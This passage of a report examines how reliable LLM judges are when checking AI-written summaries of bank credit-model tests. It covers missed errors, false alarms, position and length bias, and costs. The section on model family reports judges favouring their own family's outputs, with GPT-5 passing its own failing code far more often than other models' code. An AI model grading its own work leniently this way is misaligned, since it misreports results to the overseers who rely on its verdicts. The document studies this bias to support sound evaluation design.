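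Judges do much worse when they have to find errors in a whole document. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested this on financial documents with an F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. GPT-4o, the best model tested, scored 48%, and 38% on errors that required comparing different parts of a document, such as a text and a table. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers swapped columns and rows in a table of extracted data, which put 40 cells in the wrong place. The language model reviewing the table marked all 40 as correct and cited page numbers for them.

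False alarms are as serious a problem. In Panda's study, 9 of 14 language-model runs flagged 95% to 100% of the correct financial statements as faulty, partly because the prompt listed simplified accounting relationships that don't always hold. A program that checked 15 such relationships raised no false alarms but caught only 53% of the planted errors. A version that checked 30 caught all the errors but also flagged every correct statement.

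A judge catches more mislabeled figures when it is also given a definition of each data field. Yadav and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol to grade answers that included 44 mislabeled figures. It identified 23 when given the data, and 40 when also given a short definition of each field. False alarms rose only from 15 to 17 of 61 acceptable answers. But GPT-6.1 Sol still passed 42 of 52 answers based on an unstated choice among several possible readings of a vague question. For a bank, this suggests giving the judge one claim at a time, with the linked cells and their definitions.

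Testers should also plant errors in correct summaries to see how many the judge catches. *NumPert* (2025) lists useful changes, including replacing a number at random, making it negative, and turning it into an approximation or a range. Training a checker on such changes can help a great deal. One checker in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) was right less than 13% of the time on altered numbers that made a true claim false. After training on altered claims, its accuracy was 96% to 100%.

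LLM judges can also favor a text for the wrong reasons, which matters most when a bank uses them to choose between two summaries.

Older judge models often changed their verdict when the two texts swapped places. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports reversals in 55% of cases for four families of older open models. The problem has almost disappeared from recent models. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, swapping the texts changed at most 6 more verdicts per 100 than repeating the same comparison did for judges from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 more for two older OpenAI models.

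**Length.** Length bias differs in direction between judge models. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most judges preferred longer texts, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. Lukassen and colleagues (2026) found that all five judges they tested penalized a better answer when it contained padding. Penalizing padding is reasonable up to a point, but a judge that does so might also prefer a summary that leaves out uncertainty intervals and caveats.

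**Model family.** Many judges are too generous to texts by their own family of models, even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had judges decide whether code passed specific tests. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but when code had failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass it if the code was its own as if it came from an unrelated model. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave texts from their own family 3 to 8 percentage points more support than other judges gave the same texts. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that the grading criteria did not cause the effect, since removing them hardly changed it. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no such preference when two recent models graded against fixed criteria,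 but it tested only one model per family, so it could not rule out the preference in general.

Using a judge from another company is an easy precaution. A panel of several judges also helps, but less than its size suggests, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which one automated judge was confident and wrong. The middle verdict of three language models repeated the wrong answer in 73 of them. If three judges each missed 10% of errors, all three would miss one error in 1,000 if their misses were independent, but one in 10 if they always missed the same errors.

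### Four designs and their costs

The amount of testing a summary needs depends on how much of it a language model writes.

| Design | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template filled in by a program | Numbers and directions match the table, and every planned finding appears | A finding that nobody planned for goes unmentioned |
| Template with generated linking sentences | The same, but only for the template's own sentences | The links add causes or play down a finding |
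| Free prose with checks | The text passed the checks | The checks miss some errors, and no rule covers some claims |
| Prose beside the full table | The reader has the correct numbers | The reader doesn't look at them or can't find the right row |

The first two guarantees hold only if the program is correct, but testers can verify a program once and reuse it. A program can also reject any linking sentence that contains a number, a group's name or a comparison, which leaves little room for a factual error. Free prose has the weakest guarantee and needs the most testing, but it can combine findings in ways that no template covers.

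These designs can be combined. When managers will base an approval on a report, the required findings seem too important to leave to free-form prose. A template could state them, and generated text could then cover the remaining results, with the full table alongside and a row number after each claim. The row numbers would also let validators trace a claim to the results, which they need to do to challenge it.

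The computing costs are small. He and Martens spent €10.70 to run all five versions of their system on 100 explanations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or about 2 cents per explanation and version. Having five language models vote tripled the cost. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the same work cost €0.60 without voting. Lukassen and colleagues paid between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 verdicts for the judges from 2026. A test with six versions of the evidence, 29 runs of each and 20 claims per summary would produce 3,480 claims, which would cost about $25 to grade at the highest of those prices.

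People's time costs far more. If a validator needs two minutes to check a claim, 300 claims take ten hours. The bank also has to repeat part of the test whenever it changes the prompt or the provider updates the language model. If the bank produces only a few reports a year, a fixed template with a paragraph the validator writes may well be cheaper than a tested language model.

### What no check of the text can catch

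None of these checks tests whether the table itself is correct. If the testers assigned borrowers to the wrong employment type, or if the data contained information from after the loan decision, a summary could pass every check and still be wrong about the model. The same is true if nobody ran the test that would have exposed a weakness. If the testers had never split the defaults by employment, the self-employed would not appear in the table or the list of required findings, and coverage would be 100%.

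A program can find some of these errors by querying the tested model again. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) proposes a system that tests each claim in a draft by sending new inputs to that model. If a draft states that high debt raised an applicant's predicted risk, the system can lower the debt and check whether the predicted risk falls. This can expose a misleading attribution that comparing the draft with the SHAP table would miss.

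But the bank can't use such a query to check whether the model really misses about 45% of defaults among the self-employed. It would have to test the model on new loans and wait to see which borrowers repay.
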